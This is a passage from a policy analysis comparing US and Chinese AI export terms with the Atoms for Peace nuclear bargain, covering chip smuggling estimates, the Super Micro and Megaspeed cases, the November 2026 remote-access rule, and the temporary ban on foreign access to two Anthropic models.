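The administration always intended the programme to have security conditions. *Promoting the Stack*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, quotes the government's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which told agencies to support deals that meet "U.S.-approved security requirements and standards". The call for proposals is less definite. Applicants must describe how they will protect privacy and security, and which American cybersecurity standards, or comparable ones, they will follow. Its examples come from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Such standards help keep intruders out of a computer system but do not limit what its owner does with it.

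Applicants must also identify any destinations, users or uses that could fall under export controls. Many will not know their customers yet, so Commerce accepts preliminary information. The detailed scrutiny comes later, when a company applies for a licence to export particular goods to a particular buyer. Any promise the buyer makes about how it will use the goods would probably be a condition of that licence, which the public may never see.

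The rules do not require a buyer to keep AI out of its armed forces. The International Trade Administration lists defence among the applications a package may include, along with education, health care and farming. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954, by contrast, barred any military use of the material supplied.

Outside experts had asked for firmer rules. In December 2025, before the call came out, IFP recommended minimum conditions for any package that gives a foreign country direct access to large amounts of advanced compute. Suppliers would have to verify their customers, meet cybersecurity requirements and take measures against chip smuggling. CNAS (2025) also asked for "effective national security standards" that month. Commerce did require applicants to describe their cybersecurity, but it treats the risks posed by particular users and uses as factors to weigh in its decision. Two months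 after the call, Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, still recommended customer verification and anti-smuggling rules as conditions of support.

### The Gulf agreements and Pax Silica

The largest exports have come through agreements with individual Persian Gulf governments, which include more elements of a nuclear-style bargain. During Trump's visit to the region in May 2025, the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced a large AI campus in Abu Dhabi. According to a White House fact sheet, the Emirates agreed to align their national security rules with American ones, including protections against diversion. They also promised to invest in data centres in the United States at least as large as those in the Emirates. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved the sale of up to 35,000 advanced Nvidia chips to each of two companies,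 G42 in the Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia.

In April 2024, Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, which agreed around the same time to remove Chinese equipment from its operations. This is the clearest case of a recipient having to give up Chinese technology to get American AI.

Qatar's agreement followed on 23 November 2026. *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) gives the terms. The department agreed to authorise the export of up to 300,000 advanced chips through 2028, with up to 100,000 for QAI, Qatar's national AI company, and up to 200,000 for American-operated data centres in Qatar. The agreement sets rules for physical access to the chips, remote access to their computing power, and identifying customers. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls, will monitor compliance.

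The division of the chips may do as much for security as the rules, because American managers will still have access to two-thirds of them. IFP argues that when chips are sold directly, the United States can no longer monitor or control them once they cross the border. On that view, the written conditions matter most for the third that goes to QAI. IFP slightly overstates the problem, since inspectors could still count QAI's chips.

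The authorisation runs for about two years, so the United States can also withhold undelivered chips if Qatar breaks the rules. This leverage will shrink as the chips arrive, as nuclear suppliers' leverage did when they delivered equipment. The department's announcement lists the topics the security rules cover but not what the rules require, and it mentions no penalty. It also mentions a $1.2 trillion economic partnership that includes investment in the United States. Qatar is offering money as well as promises in return for access, which few recipients of Atoms for Peace could have done.

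Few of today's developing countries could do it either. IFP notes that American officials spent a year in intensive talks with the Emirates before the May 2025 announcement, and that the government does not have enough diplomats to repeat such talks in dozens of countries.

The State Department runs a separate group, Pax Silica, which it launched in December 2025 to make the supply of minerals, chips and other AI inputs more secure. Japan and South Korea were among the first members. Qatar, the Emirates and India joined early in 2026, and Germany and the European Union followed in June. Like the Nuclear Suppliers Group, Pax Silica brings together countries that make essential parts of a technology. But it is mainly about where members can safely buy and invest, whereas the nuclear group agreed on what its members would refuse to sell. Gahntz contrasts Pax Silica's language of partnership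 with the export programme's "buy American" message.

### What China offers

China's official texts present AI as something every country has a right to develop. President Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023 at a forum for countries in the Belt and Road, China's overseas infrastructure programme. The initiative calls for equal rights to develop and use AI regardless of a country's size or political system, and opposes exclusive groups that obstruct other countries. It asks suppliers to respect the sovereignty and laws of the countries where they provide AI, and not to use AI to interfere in those countries' internal affairs. It also urges all countries, especially major powers, to be prudent about military AI.

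Under the promise on sovereignty, the supplier agrees not to use the technology against the recipient, whereas under Atoms for Peace in the 1950s the recipient promised the supplier to use the technology in certain ways. At least on paper, the supplier's promise addresses the fear of foreign control better than anything in the American call for proposals.

In September 2024 China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, presented a plan at the United Nations to help developing countries develop their AI capabilities. China promised to hold ten training and seminar programmes by the end of 2025. The pledge is easy to verify, but small.

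Premier Li Qiang presented the Global AI Governance Action Plan at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 26 July 2025, three days after Trump signed his order. The plan supports cooperation on data centres and networks, open-source AI, shared technical standards and help for developing countries, with the United Nations as the main channel. Its safety section recommends that all governments test AI systems, manage them according to their level of risk and share information about threats. But a country does not have to follow these recommendations to receive Chinese technology, and the plan creates no inspectors.

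Li also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with Shanghai as its likely headquarters. Chinese officials said it would promote practical cooperation, help developing countries and coordinate national strategies, rules and technical standards. China launched the organisation in 2026. Its stated purposes resemble the IAEA's promotion of atomic energy, but the proposal included nothing like the agency's safeguards.

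Most of what China supplies comes from companies. Under the Digital Silk Road, the part of the Belt and Road that covers communications and computing, Chinese companies have built telephone networks, undersea cables and data centres in many developing countries. A government that already uses Huawei's network equipment can add the company's cloud services and AI chips with little negotiation. Governments need no contract to use China's open-weight models, which have spread widely.

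Chips are the weak part of the Chinese offer. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced a project that would use 3,000 of Huawei's Ascend AI chips, but her office soon withdrew the statement. The full 3,000 would have been 1 per cent of the number the United States has agreed to authorise for Qatar. In July 2025 Bloomberg reported that Huawei was offering small quantities of an older Ascend chip to possible customers in the Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Thailand. IFP still thinks China may be able to compete in smaller markets by combining modest numbers of chips with other infrastructure.

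China expects partner governments to recognise Beijing and not Taiwan, although it has long said that it attaches no political conditions to its foreign aid. That condition does not restrict how they use the aid.

### The three sets of terms compared

The American column combines the export programme, the Gulf agreements and export controls because no single American document contains all four parts of the bargain.

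| | Atoms for Peace in the 1950s | American AI exports | Chinese AI exports |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Offer** | Research reactors, leased fuel, training, technical papers | Complete AI packages from approved consortia; large numbers of chips for a few governments; some finance | Open-weight models, networks, cloud services, a few chips, training |
| **Promise** | No military use; no passing material on | No diversion of chips or remote access to forbidden users; defence uses allowed | Supplier respects the recipient's sovereignty; no specific promise from the recipient about use |
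| **Check** | Accounting and inspection, "ordinarily" | Licence reviews; customer identification and access rules, with government monitoring, in the Gulf | None in the 2023 initiative or the 2025 plan |
| **Penalty** | The United States could stop supplying | Refusal of licences; possible trade restrictions on countries that tolerate evasion | None in the 2023 initiative or the 2025 plan |

The possible trade restrictions come from the Bureau of Industry and Security's chip rule of November 2026, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). They go further than the penalties of the 1950s because the United States could punish a country merely for failing to stop evasion by companies on its territory.

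The party making the promise has changed too. Foreign governments gave guarantees to the United States under the 1954 Act, but under the export programme American companies accept obligations to their own government, and the buyer may never deal with Washington. Only the Gulf agreements and a few similar deals make another government answerable to the United States.

### Loyalty to a supplier or restraint in use

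The rules of the American programme suggest that the United States is asking buyers for loyalty more than restraint. A buyer can misuse hardware from Arizona in the same ways as hardware from Taiwan. The International Trade Administration says proposals generally have a stronger case if they are for markets where American help could sway a choice between American technology and technology from a country of concern. Applicants do not have to show that the buyer would behave well. The Department of Commerce's web page for the programme, *AI Consortia*, refers to "trusted foreign buyers" but does not define trust.

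Gahntz writes that the United States could increase the pressure by giving a country access to export-restricted parts of the AI stack only if it bought American technology for the whole stack, or by offering concessions on other issues to governments that turned down Chinese AI. Gahntz expects any administration to use access as "a carrot and stick" as long as American companies keep their technical lead.

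The programme bans Chinese models from the package but does not restrict the buyer's other purchases, so "loyalty" is too strong a word for what it requires. A ministry could subscribe to an American service and still run a Chinese open-weight model on other computers. G42 had to give up more, but in a separate arrangement with higher stakes.

Under Atoms for Peace, the United States also sometimes asked for loyalty. Its 1963 agreement with India required the Tarapur nuclear plant to use only American enriched uranium and to accept inspection.

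The main difference from Atoms for Peace is that the United States has mostly stopped asking recipients to promise not to put the technology to military use. Its rules against diversion still forbid them to pass the technology on. American AI policy restricts who gets the technology much more than what they do with it. A friendly government that used American AI to watch its own citizens or plan an attack on a neighbour might not break any published term of the export programme.

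Defenders of the programme think that the choice of supplier is a matter of security. William Kimmitt, the under secretary responsible for the programme, said in a Department of Commerce press statement that it would help to build the world's AI infrastructure on American "technology, standards, and values". IFP argues that the supplier of an American-operated cloud can identify suspicious customers and cut them off, which no American can do if a country buys from a Chinese company.

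This is a good argument for hosted access but a weaker one for packages that include open-weight models or chips the buyer will own. It also assumes that the supplier and buyer agree on what counts as misuse. India's use of the CIRUS reactor shows what can happen when they do not. A buyer that never promised to avoid a certain use can reasonably object if the supplier punishes it for that use.

Supporters of American AI exports also defend them on economic grounds. *Department of Commerce Announces New American AI Exports Program Phase* (2026) quotes Kimmitt as saying that America's continued lead in AI depends on exporting it to allies. The America First Policy Institute's *Exporting American AI to Create Jobs, Grow Our Economy, and Beat China* supports this with semiconductor figures. American companies have about half of the world semiconductor market and make roughly three-quarters of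 their sales abroad. Without foreign sales, they would have much less money to develop the next generation of chips.

Leicht's *Making American AI Export Promotion Work* argues more broadly that if American technology spreads around the world while China is still increasing its production, commerce could settle the competition between the two countries, giving them less reason for military conflict. This is possible, but China might not accept the loss of so many markets peacefully. Leicht also expects buyers to benefit from the deals.

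If the United States demanded a promise against military use, some governments would take the Chinese offer instead. Nuclear suppliers had the same problem before 1974, when France sold nuclear technology on easier terms than its competitors, and China asks even less of AI buyers than France asked of its customers. But India's choice of American reactors for Tarapur suggests that the United States could ask AI buyers for more restraint if it offered good enough financial terms.

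### Whether the programme supports deals that would happen anyway

Winter-Levy and Tawil accept that promoting AI exports can serve American interests. But they complain that the government has left the main strategic decisions to industry and has not told companies which countries matter most or how it will choose between proposals. They fear that the programme will approve deals that companies would have pursued anyway.

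By IFP's figures, American companies already accounted for more than half of the value of investment in AI data centres outside the United States in 2025, and operated over a quarter of those data centres themselves. American AI developers were also signing agreements with foreign governments without US government help. In 2025, CNAS advised the Commerce Department to spend public money only on strategically important exports that the market would not deliver.

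Consensus Drift's *An AI Exports Program Without a Map* identifies two pressures that could pull the programme away from this aim. Companies prefer easy markets, where they would find customers anyway, and officials and well-connected businesses will promote the deals they favour. Gahntz also worries about favouritism, because Commerce has no scoring system and decides by its own view of the national interest. The International Trade Administration set no limit on the number of packages and said it would approve any it found to be in the national interest. Approval was not automatic, however, as it named 33 packages in the first group from 78 applications.

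Winter-Levy and Tawil admit that the alternative also has risks. Deals that need government support are the most likely to become expensive projects with little use. IFP mentions Microsoft and G42's planned one-gigawatt data centre in Kenya, which has reportedly stalled. The countries where China competes hardest are also those that most want to keep both suppliers.

They propose that Commerce support a deal only if it has a serious customer in a country that could turn to either side, and a use that would be inconvenient to move to another supplier. In a few cases, the government would start the process by finding out what a foreign partner needs and inviting American companies to compete for the work, and the partner would choose among them. This would give recipients more influence over the terms than a menu of ready-made packages, but many of them fear depending on a supplier that is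 inconvenient to leave.

The new track for single deals could ease the problem because applicants must show evidence of a buyer and a business plan. It could also worsen it, because a company that already has a willing buyer may need help least. Commerce named the first packages only in November 2026, so it is too early to say which effect is stronger.

If the critics are right, the programme gives Washington little leverage over how buyers use AI. A government that could have bought the same service without official help has no reason to promise anything in return, and would lose little if the United States withdrew that help. Export licences give Washington more leverage, because a buyer often cannot get advanced American chips without one.

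## How AI exports have leaked and how access has been cut off

An export licence gives Washington control over a chip only while it stays with the approved buyer and serves approved customers. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but smugglers have taken hundreds of thousands of them there. Chinese companies have rented others in third countries, usually legally. American officials have also cut off customers who had done nothing wrong. In June 2026 they barred all foreigners, including citizens of allied countries, from two AI models that the American company Anthropic had released three days earlier.

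### How many chips smugglers took to China

*Diversion and resale* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing power behind AI, gives the most detailed public estimate of chip smuggling into China. It estimates that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of about 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent probability that the figure was between 290,000 and 1.6 million. The estimate is in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would provide the same compute, because smugglers deal in both older and newer models. The middle figure would be about 3 per cent of the world's AI compute but roughly a third of China's. American controls could therefore work for the great majority of exports and still fail to deny China a large part of the compute it uses.

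Epoch AI estimated the figure in two ways. The first was to count chips as they were diverted from legitimate trade. The researchers added up the allegations in indictments and news reports from 2024 and 2025, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. They lowered this total because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China, then raised it to account for undiscovered smuggling. Drawing partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud, they assumed that investigators and journalists had found about a quarter of the smuggling, with a range of 10 to 80 per cent. This gave an estimate of 530,000 H100-equivalents.

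The second method starts with the Chinese market, where Chinese law allows dealers to sell the chips. For 2024, the researchers assumed that there were between 38 and 150 dealers and that each sold between 200 and 12,000 chips a year. They multiplied the two, added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own smuggling, and estimated a total of 700,000 chips.

| Estimate | Period and unit | Middle figure | 90 per cent range |
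|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024, chips | 140,000 | 20,000 to 800,000 |
| ChinaTalk | To end of 2025, H100-equivalents | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI, from diversion | To end of 2025, H100-equivalents | 530,000 | 180,000 to 1.6 million |
| Epoch AI, from resale | To end of 2025, H100-equivalents | 700,000 | 230,000 to 2.3 million |
| Epoch AI, combined | To end of 2025, H100-equivalents | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

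These estimates are only partly independent. ChinaTalk, a newsletter about Chinese technology, projected the CNAS figure forward, and Epoch AI used the CNAS method for its resale estimate. CNAS (2025) searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. The listings implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s, but CNAS called the data patchy and probably unreliable. Two cases, the prosecution of people linked to the server maker Super Micro and a dispute over the Singaporean company Megaspeed, account for almost nine-tenths of Epoch AI's list of diversion allegations.

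Customs records offer a way to check for smuggling without relying on prosecutors or dealers. According to Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. *No Red Flags*, an analysis by Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) for the chip-research company SemiAnalysis, found that the value of Taiwanese servers in China's import records is 75 times what Taiwan reports shipping there.

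Much of the Taiwanese gap comes from bookkeeping differences. China records where a machine was made, while Taiwan records where it sent it, so a server sent through Malaysia shows up only in China's figures. The same customs category also covers ordinary servers, which anyone may sell to China. But Nanos and colleagues calculate an average value of $350,000 to $450,000 for the servers that came through Indonesia and Malaysia, and only AI servers cost that much. The trade data make it very hard to argue that smuggling is rare, but they don't show whether the true figure is nearer the bottom or the top of Epoch AI's range.

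### The Super Micro prosecution

American prosecutors won their first conviction for smuggling AI chips in December 2025. The defendant, Alan Hao Hsu, ran a shell company in Texas, and the scheme involved falsified shipping documents and more than $160 million worth of chips, according to Click2Houston's *Sugar Land man pleads guilty to smuggling AI computer chips to China* (2025).

The Super Micro case is about fifteen times as large. In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people, including company co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw, with conspiring to divert American-assembled servers to China, according to the Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*. The servers were worth about $2.5 billion. China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026) dates the start of the scheme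 to around October 2023, which is also when the Commerce Department tightened its chip controls.

Prosecutors allege that a Southeast Asian company ordered the servers at the defendants' direction, although it had no capacity to store or use so many, and that brokers then moved most of them to China. Prosecutors also allege that the defendants used false documents and dummy servers to mislead inspectors, so counting the boxes might not have revealed that any servers were missing.

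A simple calculation could have exposed the scheme sooner. News reports have identified the buyer as a Bangkok company. Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, points out that servers worth $2.5 billion would need over 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity, and that all of Thailand has only a few hundred. Robert Ingersoll reasoned similarly in 1975, when he calculated how much plutonium South Korea's supposed research plant could produce.

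One defendant, the contractor Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty in October 2026, according to Freifeld's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). Sun admitted four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to smuggle goods. Bloomberg's *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case* (2026) reports that Liaw pleaded not guilty in April. The third defendant was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the charges. The indictment is specific about only $510 million worth of servers reaching China, all from April and May 2025, so the $2.5 billion is best read as the size of the scheme, not of the proven leak.

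Prosecutions reveal only the schemes that investigators found, which may be the larger or clumsier ones. Some routes involve no front company of this kind. In *Covert Compute*, Kondi (2026) used Chinese government records and Southeast Asian trade data to trace restricted Nvidia chips, and found Chinese universities among the buyers.

### Renting chips in a third country

Chinese companies can use chips outside China by renting them over the internet, which is called remote access. A company in Malaysia, for example, can buy Nvidia servers, install them in a local data centre and rent them to a customer in China. Until November 2026, this was generally legal as long as neither the chips' owner nor its ultimate parent company was headquartered in China. Grunewald estimates that smuggled and remotely accessed chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI compute.

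The sort of inspection that works for nuclear fuel does not work for chips that are used remotely. An inspector could visit the Malaysian data centre and find every chip in its rack, but would not know who was using them without learning who had rented the servers and who was behind that customer.

Megaspeed shows that the owner of exported chips can be hard to separate from the customers who rent them. By November 2025 it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth $4.6 billion or more, and it rented servers to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. Alibaba reportedly lent Megaspeed money and took its Malaysian business as collateral. When New York Times reporters visited Megaspeed's Singapore office in 2025, they found two employees, who said that most of the directors were based in China.

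American officials suspect Megaspeed also smuggled chips. Nvidia audited the company in late 2025, at the US government's request, and could not find about 50,000 of the 136,000 chips. Two of the eight data-centre operators that Nvidia said it had visited told reporters they did not have Megaspeed's servers. Nvidia later said it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips. Megaspeed denies smuggling. Even with a cooperative manufacturer and a known list of purchases, accounting for one customer's chips took repeated visits, and outsiders still disagree about the result.

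Two people who know Alice Huang, a Chinese businesswoman who used to lead Megaspeed, told The Information that she had helped arrange shipments of about 240,000 banned chips into China. Epoch AI's April list of known cases covered only about 157,000 chips in total. If the report is right, investigators had missed many chips, as Epoch AI had assumed. But the claim depends on two unnamed people, and some of these chips may already be on the list.

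The Megaspeed case led Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, to resign on 12 November 2026, during an investigation into his affair with Alice Huang, who is not related to him. American intelligence agencies suspect her of spying for China, according to CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns in wake of affair* (2026), and President Trump said the FBI was investigating romantic and business ties between the two. Nvidia's board reinstated him 11 days later and said it had received input from senior levels of the government. *The China syndrome threatens America's AI lead even with chip controls* (2026) reports that he then testified to Congress that Nvidia had broken no trade laws and that he had not believed she was a spy.

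Whatever investigators conclude about the affair, the government had relied on Nvidia to check a customer that was spending billions of dollars on its products. Nuclear exports had a similar weakness when manufacturers wanted orders, but the Atomic Energy Commission leased out the fuel and could ask for it back.

The government was also slow. The Commerce Department opened an investigation of Megaspeed in 2024, and Nvidia put the company on a "no sell" list in June 2025, according to an official statement in ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). In November 2026 the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, complained Commerce had been late to restrict Nvidia's exports to Megaspeed. Trump suggested the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, may have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China. Good relations with another government took priority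 over enforcement in the 1970s too, when Nixon and Kissinger paid little attention to India's preparations for a nuclear test.

### The rule of 19 November 2026

A week after Huang's resignation, the Bureau of Industry and Security brought remote access under export control. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls the rule the first policy response to the scandal. The bureau's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), unusually attributes the rule's text to the Treasury and the National Security Council, and says they also directed its release.

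The main provision now requires an exporter to get a licence if it knows that advanced chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will supply significant compute to companies based in Macau or in countries under an American arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. The rule also covers companies whose ultimate parent is based in one of these places. Officials will decide each application on its merits.

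The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). About 760 H100s would reach the threshold, so a business on anything like Megaspeed's scale is far above it. The rule adds together data centres that are networked to work as one, so an operator cannot stay below the threshold by splitting its chips between such sites.

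The obligation continues after delivery, so a data centre that takes on large Chinese customers years after buying its chips needs a licence then. This improves on the export terms of the 1950s, which gave Canada no right to check what India was doing with its reactor. Existing suppliers of such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

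Morrison Foerster, a law firm that advises companies on export rules, thinks some of the bureau's statements about whether earlier remote-access arrangements were legal can be contested. India raised a similar objection over Tarapur, when Congress changed the conditions of a fuel contract already in force.

The rule also has an exception for commercial recommender systems, the programs that choose which products or videos to show a user, because the bureau considers them less of a security threat. But the same chips can train a language model, so the exception works only if someone knows what the customer is running. A company that rents out whole servers may not be able to see that.

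A separate provision requires licences for most advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, even if no Chinese company will use them, because the Bureau of Industry and Security considers the risk of diversion unacceptable. Brazil and Indonesia are also two of the contested markets where IFP wants the government to concentrate its export finance. One American agency may now offer a buyer there a loan while another decides whether to license the chips.

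American companies are exempt from the new country licences if the exporter meets reporting requirements. This favours data centres under American management, as the Qatar agreement does, but it could also create a loophole. A CBS News investigation found that some Chinese-owned companies based in the United States had leased or sold advanced chips to companies in Southeast Asia, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026). Under other rules, a subsidiary of a Chinese company would need a licence, but an American company owned by individual Chinese investors might not. Nanos and colleagues note that Chinese companies can also still build data centres inside the United States and use them from abroad.

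The new rule also formally ended the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration had issued in January 2025, in its last days. The Diffusion Rule would have sorted countries into tiers, required licences for advanced chips worldwide on terms that depended on the tier, and put certain model weights under export control for the first time. Chip companies and partner governments protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The new rule removes most of the Diffusion Rule from the regulations, including the category for model weights.

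The Diffusion Rule was more predictable than its replacement, because a government could have read it and learned in advance what its tier allowed. Under the present system, the commerce secretary can add countries to the list of five after consulting other officials, and a government that tolerates evasion risks losing its standing with American export officials. This gives Washington more flexibility and gives other governments a reason to police their own data centres, but it also makes it harder for them to know what they must do to keep their supply.

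The November rule comes closer to safeguards than any earlier AI export control, because it requires checks on who is using the chips, even after the sale. Its main weakness is that it depends on what exporters and data centres know about their customers. Smugglers have already invented customers, and the officials judging these cases have no licensing record to learn from yet.

### Open-weight models, which no supplier can recall

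Governments cannot use export rules to take back a model that people have already downloaded. Chinese companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI publish their models' weights, while most leading American models remain on their makers' computers. A government that loses access to an American service can install one of the Chinese models on any suitable computers. It won't get the best performance, but it will keep its chatbots and translation software running.

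The spread of these models is harder to measure than that of chips. Downloads of DeepSeek's app are a poor guide, because the app connects to computers that the company runs and could shut down. Counts of downloaded weights are also unreliable, because a single copy can serve a whole ministry, one programmer may download the same file ten times, and nobody records the copies that people pass on or alter. The companies that made the models could not list their users or inspect them.

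Leaked American compute may have helped to produce some of China's free AI models. Alibaba rented servers from Megaspeed. Chinese financing documents cited by Grunewald describe Moonshot AI as renting banned Nvidia servers inside China from a drone distributor, which had bought them from an offshoot of an online alcohol retailer. Moonshot AI has disputed these documents. This evidence does not establish which chips trained which model. But if smuggled or rented chips did train these models, compute that the United States tried to withhold from China has helped to produce models that every other country can use for free.

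Open-weight models also weaken any penalty a supplier might threaten. When Canada stopped supplying India after the 1974 test, India needed the Soviet Union to agree to step in. A government that wants a Chinese open-weight model needs nobody's agreement, and if it downloads the model before a dispute begins, neither Washington nor Beijing can cut off its access. This limits both the damage from unjustified cutoffs and the leverage suppliers gain from threatening justified ones.

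### The ban on foreign users in June 2026

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two models with the same technical foundation. Fable 5 was available to the public, with restrictions on sensitive subjects in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. Mythos 5 went only to trusted partners. The company had warned that Fable 5 "could be misused to cause serious damage" without its safeguards.

At 5.21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from both models. The order made no exception for allies or for Anthropic's own foreign staff. The company said it could comply only by disabling the two models for every customer, including Americans. Its other models stayed available. *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks* (Chow, 2026) describes the order as the first export control aimed at specific AI models.

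The government cited national security, and officials had reportedly found ways around the models' safeguards. If so, the order resembled an emergency product recall. Anyone could use Fable 5, and a user who bypassed its safeguards might have gotten help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. A supplier that discovers such a flaw has good reason to act within hours.

Restricting access by nationality was a strange choice, however, because an American could have used the same bypass as a foreigner. The officials were using export law, which covers foreigners' access to American technology and can count sharing a controlled technology with a foreign employee in California as an export. That probably explains why the order reached Anthropic's own staff. The order also treated a Japanese bank or a British hospital the same way as a hostile intelligence service.

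The department lifted the order on 30 June, after 18 days, and access began to return the next day. Lutnick said the models no longer needed an export licence. In exchange, Anthropic promised to search for security risks and deal with them, to contribute to standards for later models, and to inform the government of any malicious activity (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*).

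The third undertaking affects foreign customers most. It gives the American government information about misuse, which any bargain that includes a check would need. But the customers did not negotiate it, and a foreign ministry worried about surveillance may wonder what Anthropic will count as malicious. The other two undertakings concern the company's own work and place no requirements on users of its models.

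The June order demonstrated control far more effectively than four years of chip restrictions had. Both models went offline for everyone almost at once, and no inspector had to travel. Sherman (2026), in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control*, argues that controls on software and data have historically fared much worse than controls on physical goods. That is persuasive for anything a buyer can copy, but it doesn't fit hosted access. Customers never had a copy of these models, which ran on Anthropic's computers and so turned out to be easier to control than a physical chip in Malaysia.

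### Cutoffs that follow no broken promise

The June order did much less for America's reputation as a supplier. In the nuclear bargain, the supplier threatened to stop deliveries if the recipient broke a promise, but the foreign users of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had not broken any. They could not have prevented or shortened the ban, because they lost access over a suspected flaw in an American product and regained it after an American company made commitments to its own government.

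This weakens the threat as a way to influence behaviour. A recipient has less reason to keep its promises if it can lose access even when it keeps them, and a prudent government will put more effort into finding a second supplier. Officials in many countries already feared a "kill switch" in American services, and they had now seen one take effect within hours, with no notice to customers.

Allied governments' later decisions reveal little about how seriously they took the ban. Germany and the European Union joined Pax Silica in the same month as the ban, and Qatar signed its chip agreement in November. But these agreements cover minerals, investment and hardware, and Qatar will keep chips that have already arrived, so a country could want American chips because it had stopped trusting hosted American models.

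The episode may also have been too mild to be a good test. The models were three days old, so few customers can have built anything important on them, and those who had could switch to an older Anthropic model or a competitor's. An 18-day cutoff would be much more serious for a health service that had used a model for two years, though officials might hesitate longer before ordering it. We can infer little from one order against one company about how often Washington would do this or how it would treat an ally that asked for an exemption.

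In November, after the new rule came out, Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries on the list, according to Korean press reports that Nanos and colleagues cite. Dell and Super Micro reportedly told customers there that they could not deliver servers already on order. Banks suspended loans for related projects, and some data-centre operators with Chinese tenants tried to sell their chips.

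The rule requires a licence for these sales but does not ban them. If the reports are accurate, companies went further than the law because a mistake could cost them far more than a lost order. Honest Malaysian buyers would then have lost access because smugglers had used the same ports. Part of the halt may last only until companies learn how officials decide on applications. Even so, the halt would show that tighter control of leaks can make supply less reliable for everyone in the region, including the customers the American export programme is meant to win.

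A nuclear customer could prepare for a cutoff by storing fuel, and a chip owner can keep running its chips when deliveries stop. A customer of a hosted model has no similar protection, so hosting gives the supplier the most control and also makes a single order to cut off access most harmful. Buyers may remember such an order for a long time. India was still insisting on a fuel reserve more than 25 years after it lost its American supply for the Tarapur nuclear plant.

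## Whether AI has a line between civilian and military use

An inspector at the Tarapur power station could use instruments to confirm that its fresh fuel contained too little uranium-235 to explode. Nobody can measure an AI model in a similar way to show that it is civilian.

The lack of a clear line between civilian and military AI is a serious problem for anyone who wants to copy the Atoms for Peace bargain. But the nuclear line is less clear than it looks to outsiders. Governments drew it partly for convenience, and the NPT separates nuclear explosives from all other uses, so it allows some military ones.

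### How inspectors use enrichment levels

The Congressional Research Service (2026) gives the usual levels of uranium-235 as less than 5 per cent for power reactors, 20 per cent for some research reactors and about 90 per cent for weapons. Kemp, Lyman and colleagues (2024) write in *Science* that uranium at 3 to 5 per cent cannot sustain an explosive chain reaction. Above about 6 per cent it can sustain a fast chain reaction, but near that level a weapon would need an impossibly large mass.

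The IAEA's safeguards glossary also gives numbers for how much missing material matters and how quickly inspectors must notice the loss. A "significant quantity" is roughly the amount from which somebody might be able to make a nuclear explosive, allowing for losses in manufacturing. The conversion time is how long a government would need to turn the material into the metal parts of a bomb if it had everything else ready. The total weights of uranium in the table are calculated from the IAEA's figures for uranium-235.

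| Share of uranium-235 | Civilian use | Significant quantity | Conversion time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7% (natural) | Fuel for reactors such as CIRUS | 10 tonnes of uranium | 3 to 12 months |
| 3 to 5% | Fuel for most power reactors | 75 kg of uranium-235, in about 1,500 kg of uranium at 5% | 3 to 12 months |
| Just under 20% | Research reactors and some new power reactor designs | 75 kg of uranium-235, in about 380 kg of uranium | 3 to 12 months |
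| About 90% | Some research reactors that make medical isotopes | 25 kg of uranium-235, in about 28 kg of uranium | 7 to 10 days, as metal |

The significant quantity for plutonium is 8 kilograms. The conversion time is one to three months for plutonium in spent fuel and 7 to 10 days for plutonium metal.

### Why the 20 per cent limit is partly a convention

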